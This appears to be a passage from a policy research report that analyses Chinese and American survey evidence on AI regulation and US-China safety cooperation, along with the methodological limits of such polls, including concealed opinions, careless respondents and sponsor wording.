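Every pair has one winner and one loser, so proposals win 50% of the time on average. A marginal mean above 50% means that a feature makes people more likely to choose a proposal, averaged over its other features. Across the seven countries, proposals that put safety first won about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%, a gap of 12 points. People also preferred governments (mode) and international regulation (level), but these gaps were only about a quarter as large.

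A 12-point gap understates how often safety won a direct contest. Both proposals could have the same objective, and one of them still had to win. The software never showed two completely identical proposals, so of the seven possible rivals to any given proposal, three shared its objective and four had the other one. Pairs with the same objective pull the marginal means towards 50%. If *q* is the share of direct contests that safety won, then

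0.12 = 4/7 × (2*q* − 1),

which makes *q* about 0.605. When people had to choose between a safety proposal and an innovation proposal, then, they chose safety about 60% of the time. The same calculation gives international regulation about 53% of its direct contests with national regulation. That is a majority, but a thin one, and it didn't include the two leading AI powers.

| Choice | Seven countries together | China | United States |
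|---|---|---|---|
| Safety or innovation | Safety, by 12 points | Slight lean to safety, not statistically significant | Safety |
| Governments or technology firms | Governments, by about 3 points | Governments, the largest preference of any country | Governments |
| International or national level | International, by about 3 points | National | No clear preference |

For China's lean towards safety, the p-value was 0.072. This means that if Chinese people had no preference, about 7% of samples like this one would show a lean at least as large in one direction or the other. A p-value above the usual 5% threshold doesn't prove that there is no preference, and the Chinese p-value fell below 5% when Lundgren and Tallberg dropped the weights. Chinese respondents probably lean towards safety less than Americans do, and perhaps only slightly.

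That lean is weak even though Chinese respondents support regulating AI. When asked whether AI requires regulation, they averaged 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, the highest of any country, compared with 5.4 for Americans. The lead over the United States is weak evidence of stronger support, because Chinese respondents also rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to differences in how people use rating scales. But trusting AI and wanting rules for it clearly go together in China, perhaps because people find a technology easier to trust when they expect the government to supervise it.

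### Why a preference for national rules leaves room for a deal

In the experiment, "national" and "international" describe the level at which a regulation applies. The description of each proposal included nothing about the United States or about whether China had promised anything to another government. Many international agreements work through national rules, so a Chinese respondent who insists that China regulate Chinese AI could still accept an agreement with the United States. For example, the two governments could agree that every company must test powerful models for their ability to help build biological weapons, and each could then pass its own law and enforce it against its own companies.

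In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian, one of the researchers behind the Tsinghua survey, recommends measures of this kind: talks between experts, communication about major incidents, joint discussions on evaluating AI models and confidence-building in military AI. The survey didn't test these recommendations, which are Xiao's expert opinion, but none of them would require China to hand regulatory power to anyone else.

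Respondents also couldn't reject both proposals, so the result doesn't show whether Chinese people would reject international rules outright. When the researchers predicted support for each combination of features, support in China was highest for government regulation at the national level, whether the aim was safety or innovation. But the combination of safety, government authority and international regulation also did relatively well in China, Europe and the United States, so it is probably the best candidate for a design with some appeal in both China and the United States.

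In the Chicago Council's telephone survey, 77% agreed that China should be more willing to make decisions within the United Nations, even if it sometimes had to accept a policy that wasn't its first choice (NORC, *2025 Chicago Council Survey*, 2025). This seems to contradict the preference for national AI rules. But agreeing with a single statement is easy, and respondents may have felt that China, which has a veto in the UN Security Council, would rarely have to give up anything important there. The two results suggest that Chinese people accept international decisions in general but want their own government in charge of AI.

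The preference for national rules would be an obstacle to an international agency with power over Chinese companies, to foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres and, even more, to pooled development. The preference was strong for AI in warfare, the area where respondents in most of the other countries most clearly favoured international regulation. A treaty on autonomous weapons may therefore need to leave more of the checking to each government than its supporters abroad would like.

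### What students at China's top universities said

Only one of these surveys asked Chinese respondents directly whether safe AI depends on working with the United States. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students, about half at Tsinghua and half at Peking University, from April 18 to 20, 2024. They recruited the students on online forums open only to each university's students and paid them 3 to 20 yuan. The answers don't represent the Chinese public, but they are still of interest because these universities educate many of China's future officials and engineers.

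Most of the students (60.7%) disagreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States," while 25.7% agreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. A habit of agreeing with statements can't explain the majority who disagreed. But that majority includes anyone who expected AI to be unsafe even with cooperation, and the question didn't mention any downside to cooperating. The question also had political implications, as Corvino and Li acknowledge, because Beijing favours cooperation too.

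The same students weren't much afraid that AI would wipe out humanity. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. About 64% rejected the idea that AI could threaten the human race, and 17% accepted it. If 60.7% thought safe AI needed cooperation and 64% saw no threat to humanity, at least 24% of the students held both views.

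The students' answers are consistent, because AI can be unsafe without killing everyone. When they ranked the risks of AI, 27% put surveillance or loss of privacy first, more than chose any other risk, and they also worried about misinformation and political tension. A student could consider extinction far-fetched and still think that two governments competing to automate their armed forces would cause accidents that only an agreement would prevent. AI could also increase the risk of nuclear war, which the students ranked above AI, for example if a faulty warning system led to a nuclear exchange.

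Respondents who ranked AI last among five causes of extinction could still think it deserved precautions. Existential risk got the second-highest number of first choices when the question was about AI's risks alone. American adults also ranked AI last in a similar 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, so the ranking isn't unique to China.

Support for cooperation didn't extend to stopping AI development. Only 35% of the students supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large-scale AI systems, and 43% opposed it. A year earlier, soon after an open letter drew news coverage to the idea, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a similar pause. Because the students were asked about a worldwide pause, their opposition can't be explained only by a fear that China would fall behind while others continued, although some may have feared that a pause would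 preserve the American lead.

An earlier survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a research group in Beijing, found even less support. Only 27% of its Chinese respondents wanted a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. But 91% wanted to require an ethics, safety and governance framework for every large AI model used in social services. These results suggest that common safety standards would win public support in China much more easily than a mutual slowdown.

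## How far can survey answers from China be trusted?

Surveys in China can mislead in three ways. Pollsters may miss large parts of the population, officials may keep some questions off the questionnaire, and respondents may give a safe answer instead of their real opinion, which political scientists call preference falsification. Weighting can partly correct an unbalanced sample, but it can't make up for missing questions or hidden opinions.

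### Who pollsters can reach

The best surveys of Chinese opinion date largely from the 2000s, according to *What We Know About Public Opinion in China, and Why It Matters* (Truex 2025). For these, Chinese and Western universities interviewed people face to face and used satellite positioning to find hard-to-reach people. Such projects have since become more difficult, and many researchers now use online opt-in panels. Panel volunteers tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population, and Communist Party members are often overrepresented. Some volunteers take surveys almost as a job and rush through them. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately covered Tibetans or Uyghurs, and weighting cannot represent a group missing from the sample.

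The Carter Center says the China Pulse sample matched the population on age, gender and region, but does not say the same of education or income. If the sample included too many well-off people, its average rating of the United States was probably a little too high. Respondents earning at least 200,000 yuan a year rated the country 40 out of 100, while those earning less rated it 34. Even if the share of high earners in the sample were 30 percentage points too high, the average would be only about 2 points too high (0.30 × 6).

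The telephone survey for the Chicago Council and the Carter Center depended on people agreeing to talk. Kafura and colleagues report that interviewers had a list of 91,806 mobile numbers, made up to eight attempts per number and completed 1,002 interviews. That is about one interview for every 92 numbers, although interviewers may not have tried them all. NORC found that the respondents were slightly better educated than the population in the census.

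### What they may ask

Foreign-sponsored social surveys in China need official approval. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *涉外调查管理办法* (Measures on Foreign-Related Surveys, 2004) cover any survey that a foreign organisation commissions, funds or helps to run, or whose results go to one. If the subject is social rather than commercial, a licensed agency must submit the questionnaire and survey plan to the authorities, who have 20 working days to decide and can take 10 more. The agency needs approval again to change an approved project. The measures forbid surveys that could endanger national unity, harm the national interest or undermine social stability.

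These categories are broad enough to make an agency cautious. An official could object to a question about letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, and an agency that wants its licence renewed might drop the question before submitting anything. The measures are old but still in use. The Chongqing Municipal Bureau of Statistics' *重庆市统计行政许可、行政检查裁量权实施规范* (2025), a local guide to issuing permits, cites them as a legal basis. According to China Economic Review's *Gallup withdraws from China*, strict rules had long made it hard for Gallup to poll the public in China.

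Researchers do still ask about sensitive subjects, such as Taiwan, which China Pulse asked about. But the published methods for China Pulse and the telephone survey don't show whether officials reviewed the questions. The absence of a question about an AI treaty could therefore be due to censorship, caution or lack of interest.

Approval can also affect the answers. The first page of an approved questionnaire must show the agency's licence number, the approving office and the approval number, so respondents know that the state is aware of the survey. They may also have heard official warnings about foreign questionnaires. In March 2025, five weeks before the telephone survey began, the Ministry of State Security said that foreign spies were using surveys and small rewards to draw people into collecting intelligence (Global Times, *Foreign espionage agencies conduct intelligence collection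 under guise of surveys*, 2025). The ministry was mainly concerned about emailed surveys and data on weather, earthquakes and the sea, but anyone who applied the warning more widely might have refused to take part or answered cautiously.

### Whether people answer frankly

Truex quotes the economist Yasheng Huang's observation that some Chinese respondents treat a survey like an exam and look for the standard answer. Others may fear the consequences of a wrong answer. Truex has never heard of anyone getting into trouble over a survey answer, but respondents have no way of knowing how safe they are.

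People who are uncomfortable with a survey question may skip it. Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, compared how often people skipped questions about their government with how often they skipped harmless ones. In many authoritarian countries, people skipped questions about the government no more often than people in democracies did. China was an exception, and Truex estimates that about 10% of its citizens are uncomfortable revealing their views of the regime. Skipping is more common among older, rural and less educated people, whom online panels tend to miss, so a panel can make the Chinese public look more outspoken than it is.

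Counting skipped questions doesn't detect people who answer untruthfully. For that, researchers use list experiments, which estimate how many people hold a sensitive view without any of them having to state it. The following example uses invented numbers:

1. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups.
2. The first group reads four harmless statements. Each person reports how many they accept, but not which ones. The average is 2.1.
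3. The second group reads the same four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the central government." The average is 2.7.
4. Because the groups are random, they should accept the same number of harmless statements on average. The difference, 2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6, therefore comes from the sensitive statement, which implies that 60% accept it.
5. Researchers compare this with the answers to a direct question. If 85% say they trust the government when asked directly, the gap is 25 percentage points.

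Someone who accepts all five statements still reveals their view, so researchers choose harmless items that few people would accept together. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) asked people how many groups they trusted from a list of neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police.

### What the list experiments found

Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) ran two online surveys in 2020, with about 2,000 respondents each. About 95% supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but only 65% to 70% did according to a list experiment, in which respondents say how many items on a list they agree with but not which ones. Robinson and Tannenberg (2019) found gaps of 24.5 to 26.5 points between the two methods in an online survey, according to Truex.

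Other researchers found smaller gaps. Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people online between April and June 2018, soon after China removed the term limit on its presidency. They also report earlier results from Tang (2016), who used a nationally representative face-to-face survey, and Li, Shi and Zhu (2018), who used an online sample. Hickel's *Support for government in China* gives the levels of support that several of these studies imply.

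| Study | Sample | Sensitive view | Share holding it, by list experiment | Gap from direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Face to face, 2012–13 | Trust in central government | 88% | 4 points |
| Li, Shi and Zhu | Online | Trust in national leaders | 62% | 28 points |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | Online | Confidence in national government | 66% | About 25 points |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Trust in central government | 77% | 14 points |
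| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Trust in local government | 67% | 5 points |
| Nicholson and Huang | Online, 2018 | Support for removing the term limit | 37% | 23 points |
| Carter, Carter and Schick | Online, 2020 | Support for Xi Jinping | 65–70% | 25–30 points |

The term-limit figures exclude people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question. In the list experiment, estimated support among these people was 44%, so more than half of them seem to have opposed the change.

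Researchers disagree about which of these gaps to believe. Carter, Carter and Schick think Tang's respondents had too little anonymity, partly because people in face-to-face interviews sometimes count list items on their fingers. They also suspect their own method missed some concealment, since people who fear online surveillance may not trust a list either. If they are right, real support is lower than the list experiments suggest.

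Others think list experiments can exaggerate concealment. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) cites evidence that preference falsification may be less common than scholars assume, and that direct questions sometimes work better than lists. Careless counting could be one cause of the exaggeration. In the invented example, if people with the longer list undercounted by an average of 0.1 items, the estimate would fall from 60% to 50% even with nobody hiding anything. Researchers can test for this with a fifth statement that nobody has a reason to hide. If the list estimate for that statement is also well below the share who agree when asked directly, poor counting is the likely explanation.

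List experiments are also imprecise. Nicholson and Huang estimated trust in local government at 67%, but the 95% confidence interval included 50%. The margin of error was therefore at least 17 points, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Social norms, as well as fear, can lead people to give the approved answer. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behaviour to impress others were more likely to overstate trust in the central government. Some respondents may have been following such a norm, much as people elsewhere exaggerate how often they vote.

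### Are America and AI sensitive subjects?

Research on whether people in China hide their views in surveys has focused on their opinions of the country's leaders and institutions. It would be a mistake to apply these findings directly to opinions about the United States or AI, because how much people hide depends on the subject, and a person can call chatbots dangerous without criticising the Communist Party. Dai (2014) ran a list experiment in Beijing and found that people censored themselves particularly on fundamental political questions.

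Almost everybody in the telephone survey was willing to say whether the United States was a friend, as the two published shares add up to 100%. Respondents may have felt safe discussing the subject, but they may also have known which answer was standard, because criticising Washington carries little risk in China and praising it might seem unpatriotic.

Questions about who should control AI are closer to the sensitive subjects. In the conjoint experiment, Chinese respondents preferred government regulation more strongly than respondents in any other country, and a distrustful respondent might have hesitated to choose technology firms over the state. But each proposal combined three features, so a person who chose one in which firms wrote the rules could appear to be choosing it for its emphasis on safety. Fear may have inflated the preference for government regulation, but it is less likely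 to explain the slight preference for safety over innovation, since neither option was disloyal.

### When official messages change minds

Even a frank answer may repeat something a person learned from state media. In *The Effects of Television News Propaganda*, Pan, Shao and Xu (2020) showed Chinese respondents videos that resembled state television news. The respondents moved towards the policy positions in the videos, and the effect was still present up to 48 hours later. The researchers concluded that the videos had apparently persuaded people. A list experiment wouldn't detect this persuasion, because it measures whether people conceal their opinions.

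Nationalist entertainment can have a similar effect. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao showed more than 6,800 respondents real clips from television dramas, newscasts and state-backed social media accounts. The clips increased anger and hostility to foreigners, and the hostility lasted up to a week. People in China see such material repeatedly, so the lasting effect could be larger than a single viewing suggests.

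Wilson Center's *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* examined 1,776 editorials about the United States published between 2004 and 2023 in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Since about 2018 or 2019, the paper has also more aggressively portrayed America as a dangerous power that wants to harm China. The Carter Center cites two surveys by different pollsters in which favourable views of the United States fell from 39% in 2020 to 23.5% in 2024. The editorials may have contributed, but the trade war, the pandemic and American restrictions on chip exports also gave Chinese people reasons to think worse of the United States.

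Diplomacy can move opinion in the other direction, as the tariff truce of May 2025 did. The share of Chinese respondents who thought trade with the United States strengthened their country's security rose from 68% before the announcement to 74% after it, and support for friendly cooperation rose more. The survey can't show how much of these increases came from people changing their minds and how much came from people feeling freer to express goodwill once their government had made a deal.

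However, Chinese respondents don't always rate the United States more warmly when relations improve. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, the two governments opened talks on several disputes (Miller 2026, *Trump’s China cacophony not music to American ears*). Yet the average rating that China Pulse respondents gave the United States fell from 37 in the summer pilot to 34 in the main survey at the end of the year, and more of them called it a threat. The researchers used the pilot to refine their questions, so the new wording may explain part of the change.

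### What a reader can infer

The telephone survey, the Tsinghua survey and China Pulse recruited people in different ways, and all found both distrust of the United States and interest in cooperation. An unbalanced sample is therefore unlikely to explain that combination. Kafura and colleagues also take some confidence from similar results in earlier surveys. But the surveys could agree and still be wrong if people hide their views whenever they are asked directly.

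To test how much concealment each finding could withstand, the table takes four answers that fit official messages and subtracts 14 and then 28 points. These are the gaps found in studies by Nicholson and Huang and by Li, Shi and Zhu for trust in the central government or national leaders. Nobody has measured the gaps for these four questions, so the results are a stress test, not estimates of real opinion.

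| Answer | Reported | Minus 14 points | Minus 28 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States is not a friend (telephone survey) | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| The United States is a threat (China Pulse) | 73% | 59% | 45% |
| Trust in AI (Edelman's lower figure) | 72% | 58% | 44% |
| Safe AI needs US-China cooperation (student survey) | 61% | 47% | 33% |

After the larger correction, most Chinese respondents would still say the United States isn't a friend, and trust in AI would be 12 points above the American figure of 32%. The exact percentages are much less certain. Concealment could also bias answers in the opposite direction, for example if nationalists hide their hostility while Beijing is seeking better relations with Washington.

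Comparisons between two answers from the same survey are more reliable when neither answer is politically risky. For example, in the Tsinghua survey, more people worried about AI in weapons-related fields than about uncontrolled AI. A habit of giving politically safe answers would probably affect both worries similarly. The students' majority for cooperation is less reliable, because it disappears after the smaller correction.

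## How firm are Americans' answers?

Americans have little reason to fear answering a pollster honestly. The bigger concerns are that they may not have had an opinion about AI and China before being surveyed, and that some people may answer online surveys without reading the questions. Even allowing for both problems, there is strong evidence that large majorities support human control of AI and keeping advanced technology from China. Support for an agreement with China is much less certain.

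### Opinions made up on the spot

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had tossed a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so. Converse concluded that many respondents had no opinion and answered more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

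A simple model shows how many people might be guessing. Suppose a share *s* of the public has a fixed opinion and everyone else tosses a coin each time. Then

share on the same side twice = *s* + (1 − *s*)/2.

Setting this to 0.65 gives *s* = 0.30, so seven in ten would be guessing. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a later analysis of the same survey, rejected the idea that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes. It argued that a person can have a true attitude and still give different answers at different times.

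John Zaller's 1992 theory explains how survey answers can shift. People hold many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and their answer is a weighted average of whichever ones come to mind, according to a summary on adambrown.info, a site of political science notes. A voter may sincerely believe both that China cheats and that uncontrolled AI endangers everyone, but their answer about a treaty could depend on the previous question or that morning's news.

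The AI polls show signs of non-attitudes. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March 2026 how AI would affect "U.S. competition with China", 30% weren't sure, compared with 10% who weren't sure how it would affect medical research. The figure for competition with China rose to 40% among people who hadn't used AI in the past month. It's also unclear whether the 43% who expected a negative impact meant that America would fall behind or that the rivalry would become more dangerous. A third of Pew's respondents didn't know which country leads in AI, and "none of the above" was the most popular answer when RAND asked who should run AI.

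People who guess distort a poll's results more than people who say they are unsure. Guessing is more likely when a question has no "not sure" option, as in American Compass's questions about chip exports.

Annenberg also interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. Their two answers on AI's overall impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64. In the coin-toss model the correlation roughly equals *s*, so about 64% would have fixed opinions, twice the share implied by Converse's typical question. The comparison favors the AI poll, because Converse's interviews were two years apart and Annenberg's calculation covers only 1,089 of the 1,241. But even people's answers about how often they used AI, which they should know, had a correlation of only 0.66. Most Americans therefore seem to have a real view of AI in general, but Annenberg didn't repeat its question about China.

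The best evidence that some Americans see merit in opposing arguments comes from the University of Maryland survey that asked about a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full questionnaire. On mandatory testing of AI programs, 83% found it convincing that the government should prevent harm in advance, and 60% that the government should wait for clear evidence of a problem, so at least 43% found both arguments convincing.

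Some support for the weapons treaty was also lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 66% of respondents rated the treaty above 5, 18% gave it exactly 5 and 16% rated it lower. When they had to choose, 74% favoured it, so at least eight percentage points of that support came from people who rated it 5 or lower.

When considerations conflict, a single survey can find opposite majorities. *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, reports that 77% wanted free speech to be the government's main priority in AI law, while 74% thought protecting people from misinformation was more important than free speech. At least 51% must have given both answers. Only 47% put free speech in politics first when the question added that some deceptive content would slip through. Many Americans have similarly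 conflicting views on China, since at least a fifth want both friendly cooperation and a ban on sensitive technology sales. Americans' support for AI rules also weakens when a question mentions falling behind.

### What 85% agreement means

Some people agree with almost any statement, a tendency known as acquiescence. YouGov cites the criticism that agree-or-disagree questions therefore inflate support. A pollster can measure this by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. If 60% of one half agree that a treaty would make America safer and 50% of the other half agree that it wouldn't, at least 10% of people would apparently agree with both.

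Suppose a share *a* of respondents would agree with anything. Then

reported agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × agreement among everyone else.

If 15% of respondents would agree with any statement, reported agreement of 85% means 82% agreement among everyone else. Even if 30% would, the figure is 79%. Acquiescence therefore can't explain the largest majorities, but it could matter a great deal for smaller ones. For example, the AI Policy Institute found 55% support for sharing safety standards with other countries. If 15% would have supported any proposal, only 47% of the rest were in favour.

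*AI Principles*, a survey about safety advocates' proposals, allows a rough check for acquiescence. It found that 83% agreed humanity must remain in control of AI, and 85% agreed humans should be able to override it. Earlier in the survey, the same respondents had chosen between a statement for human control and one for giving AI more independence because "speed and scale matter". In that question, 77% chose control and 11% chose independence. Acquiescence may account for some of the difference between the 77% and the higher figures, but most people chose control even after reading an argument against it.

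### Careless and false answers

Some respondents on opt-in panels don't read the questions or answer them truthfully, because they only want the reward. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested ways to find them in a Pew survey of 11,114 adults from November 2024. The survey included four trap questions about things that almost certainly weren't true of anyone in the sample. For example, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had invented. In all, 18% claimed at least one of these things.

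Mercer compared these traps with a commercial system that tests people before the survey and with a search for respondents' names and addresses in a national voter file. The table shows what remained after each method.

| Screening method | Share of sample removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average advantage of the first answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
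| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Commercial prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Voter-file match | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

Matching respondents to voter files made the data worse because many careful respondents refused to give their names and addresses, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter.

Mercer had weighted all these results to match the population on age, gender, education, race and region, so weighting alone doesn't solve the problem. Weighting can even make it worse, because bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, and a pollster short of young people will count each supposed young person more heavily. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes how an opt-in poll may have misled the public about Holocaust denial among young adults. Opt-in findings about young Americans' views of China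 therefore need support from a probability panel. Pew's own panel supports the finding that young people care less about leading in AI.

Attention checks help, but their quality varies. The AI Policy Institute weights respondents by whether they passed such checks. According to Mercer, many common checks miss most bogus respondents and sometimes flag honest ones. The Maryland researchers used a stricter test, which disqualified people who claimed to have won an Olympic gold medal or obtained a licence to operate a submarine in the past week. They needed a stricter test because they recruited partly through Cint, whose marketplace supplied Mercer's sample.

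Bogus answers distort rare opinions much more than common ones. Even if 18% of the Maryland sample had given bogus answers and all of them had favoured the weapons treaty, 68% of the others would still have supported it. But only 10% told YouGov that American companies should share AI research with Chinese companies. If 7% of the sample had picked that answer without thinking, support among the others would be about 3%. YouGov's panel may be cleaner than the one Mercer tested, but the 10% figure is still too unreliable to support a theory.

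Careless respondents can also blur differences between the parties. In Mercer's survey, people who gave nonsensical or irrelevant written answers claimed to have voted for Trump over Harris by 29 points. Mercer thinks such people may name whoever won, since similar respondents in an earlier study mostly claimed to have voted for Biden in 2020. If people who agree with everything also call themselves Trump voters, Trump voters will look more supportive of regulation than they are.

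Removing bogus respondents doesn't make the remaining volunteers representative either. The unscreened sample had Trump and Harris tied at 48%, close to the actual result, because bogus Trump voters made up for a shortage of real ones. Harris led by three points after screening with trap questions, and by six and seven points with the other methods.

### Who paid for the question

Many AI polls have sponsors that want a particular policy, including safety groups, supporters of competition with China and organisations close to a political party. The Human Artistry Campaign, whose March 2026 poll found AI guardrails more popular than leading China, represents people whose work AI threatens. Jones quotes the campaign calling the subject "a vote-moving issue". But the poll doesn't show how many people would accept a Chinese lead in exchange for guardrails.

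The campaign's 2025 poll of Trump voters shows how wording can favour a sponsor. Hot Air's *Overwhelming Majority of Trump Voters Back AI Guardrails* (2025) reports that 87% agreed AI developers should get artists' permission before training on their work, and that "effective guardrails" were needed to "protect people from being exploited". Hardly anyone favours exploitation, so this wording makes it easy to agree. A poll that also mentioned what licensing might cost American companies, or that Chinese companies might not pay for it, would be a better guide to how voters would react in a real debate.

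The Maryland survey can't show how many supporters of the weapons treaty accepted that it might help an enemy. In the full questionnaire, the argument that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage began with claims that AI weapons would be more accurate, save civilians and keep soldiers safer. Some respondents who found the argument convincing may have been thinking of those benefits.

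The order of questions matters too. In *AI Principles*, respondents read six pairs of long statements before rating a ban on superintelligence. Statement A was the cautious position in every pair, so if the pollster always showed it first, it had the advantage that Mercer measured. Respondents had also read repeated warnings about monopolies, manipulation of children and loss of control before they reached the ban. 69% agreed with the ban, but 24% weren't sure, compared with 13% or 14% for most of the other statements about control.

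It also helps to look for results that a sponsor plays down. FIRE headlined its release with strong support for free speech, but support was only 47% on the question that named a drawback.

Comparing sponsored polls with independent ones shows how much sponsors affect the results. Tech Oversight, a group critical of large technology companies, asked 1,800 registered voters in December 2025 whether they agreed with a series of statements about AI (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll and Annenberg asked the public about some of the same subjects in 2026.

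| Subject | Sponsored poll | Independent poll |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Tech Oversight: 69% agree AI will eliminate or reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac: about 70% think AI will cut jobs; Annenberg: 58% expect a negative impact |
| Children online | Tech Oversight: 63% agree AI will expose young people to harmful content | Annenberg: 61% expect a negative impact on children's safety |
| Human control | *AI Principles*: 83% agree humanity must stay in control | AP-NORC: about 80% call it extremely or very important |
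| Regulation | AI Policy Institute: 78% prefer mandatory safeguards to no regulation | Annenberg: 68% say the government has done too little |

The sponsored figures are mostly a little higher, but the independent polls also found a majority every time. Sponsors seem to have more influence through the questions they choose and the drawbacks they leave out.

### Which results hold up

An opinion is more likely to be real if pollsters with different aims find it, or if it lasts from one survey to the next. Repetition alone can mislead, because people choosing at random between two answers would split about evenly every time. They would not keep producing a two-thirds majority, though. In Annenberg's probability panel, 65% said in early 2026 that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 68% said so that summer. Real opinions can also change quickly when people learn more. Opposition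 to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% over the same months.

Views of whether AI is good or bad are less settled. Napolitan News Service (2026) found registered voters evenly divided in March 2026, with 39% answering "good" and 39% "bad". "Good" had led by one point in June 2023 and by 20 points in July 2025. The recent decline is probably real, because Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a similar shift in Quinnipiac polling. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in a year, to 55%.

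Americans support human control of weapons in polls commissioned by groups that often disagree about regulation. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank wary of heavy AI rules, found that 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of both Democrats and Republicans. ARI (2026), which favours more regulation, reported that three-quarters of Americans supported limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance. Morning Consult ran both polls, so they could share a flaw, but the AP-NORC probability panel also found very strong support for human control of AI in general.

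Americans' support for keeping technology from China is also firm. Support for a ban on sensitive high-tech sales barely changed between the Chicago Council's 2025 and 2026 surveys, and American Compass, using a different kind of sample, found majority support for a ban on chip sales.

More Americans favor safety rules than favor racing China, but the size of that lead is uncertain. Swartz reports that Change Research found a majority for stricter rules in both 2025 and 2026. In Napolitan's poll of voters, a plurality of 43% said light regulation was a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China lead, while 33% said the opposite and 23% were unsure. The polls also differ on which party is more cautious. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats in the Change Research poll, but in Napolitan's, 48% of Republicans called light regulation the bigger risk, compared with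 42% of Democrats.

Large majorities supported the weapons treaty in both Maryland surveys, but support fell between them, perhaps partly because the sample changed. The Fulcrum notes that the 2024 survey covered registered voters, while the 2025 survey covered all adults. In 2024, most respondents also found convincing the argument that international agencies might abuse their power. Opponents of any AI inspectorate would surely raise the same objection.

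Support for a joint safety agreement with China hasn't passed either test. Until pollsters repeatedly ask questions that name China and set out the terms, nobody can tell how many Americans have a settled view of such an agreement.

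## Does majority support in a poll make an agreement politically possible?

Majority support in a poll does not by itself make an agreement politically possible. Leaders must be able to adopt the agreement and keep it in force without more political damage than they will accept, and poll majorities have been poor predictors of both. In 1979 most Americans favoured an agreement with Moscow to limit nuclear weapons, but the Senate never voted on the treaty that President Jimmy Carter signed. In 2018 most Americans wanted to stay in the Iran nuclear deal, but President Donald Trump left it. Polls are more useful for working out which voters a leader would have to satisfy and how much those voters care.

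### Do leaders follow opinion or make it?

Some political scientists argue that public opinion constrains leaders through elections. A president who signs an unpopular agreement gives opponents a campaign issue, and senators have to defend their votes at home. Voters needn't follow foreign policy closely, because political opponents will tell them about an unpopular deal before the next election. Leaders who expect this will drop some options before anyone proposes them, so much of the public's influence would not appear in a list of treaties signed and rejected. If this is right, the rise in support for friendly cooperation with China to 57% has widened the range of deals a president can safely offer Beijing.

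Others think leaders do the most to shape public opinion. Most voters will never read an AI agreement and will take their view of it from party leaders and commentators. Both groups have little reason to take sides until there is a text to dispute, and companies will then lobby on clauses that no pollster mentioned. A poll taken before that point measures reactions to a description that no party leader has attacked yet.

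*Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro, 1983) is the classic evidence for the constraint view. It identified 357 significant shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 and checked which way policy had moved by about a year later. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases and in the opposite direction in 22%, and in most of the rest it didn't change. When policy changed, it moved with opinion about 66% of the time (43 / (43 + 22)), compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance. The match was closest for large, lasting shifts on issues people cared about.

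Of 556 significant changes in Americans' policy views, only 13% were 20 points or more, and most of those took many years. Support for cooperation with China rose 17 points between 2024 and 2026, which is close to that size. There is no comparable series of polls on a joint AI safety agreement.

Later work gave less support to the constraint view. According to Martin Gilens's *Affluence and influence*, the political scientist Alan Monroe found only a modest match between public preferences and policy in the 1960s and 1970s and a weaker one in the next two decades, though he too found a better match on issues the public thought important.

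Page himself became much more sceptical. In a talk summarised by Carnegie Endowment (2013), he ranked business leaders as the most influential group, followed by policy experts and then labour leaders, and said average citizens had no significant influence. Research on foreign policy used three decades of surveys to test whose views best predicted those of policymakers. It also found that the public's views had considerably less effect than those of business leaders, except under particular conditions. Policymakers' survey answers are not the same as policies, though, and experts may get some of their views from business.

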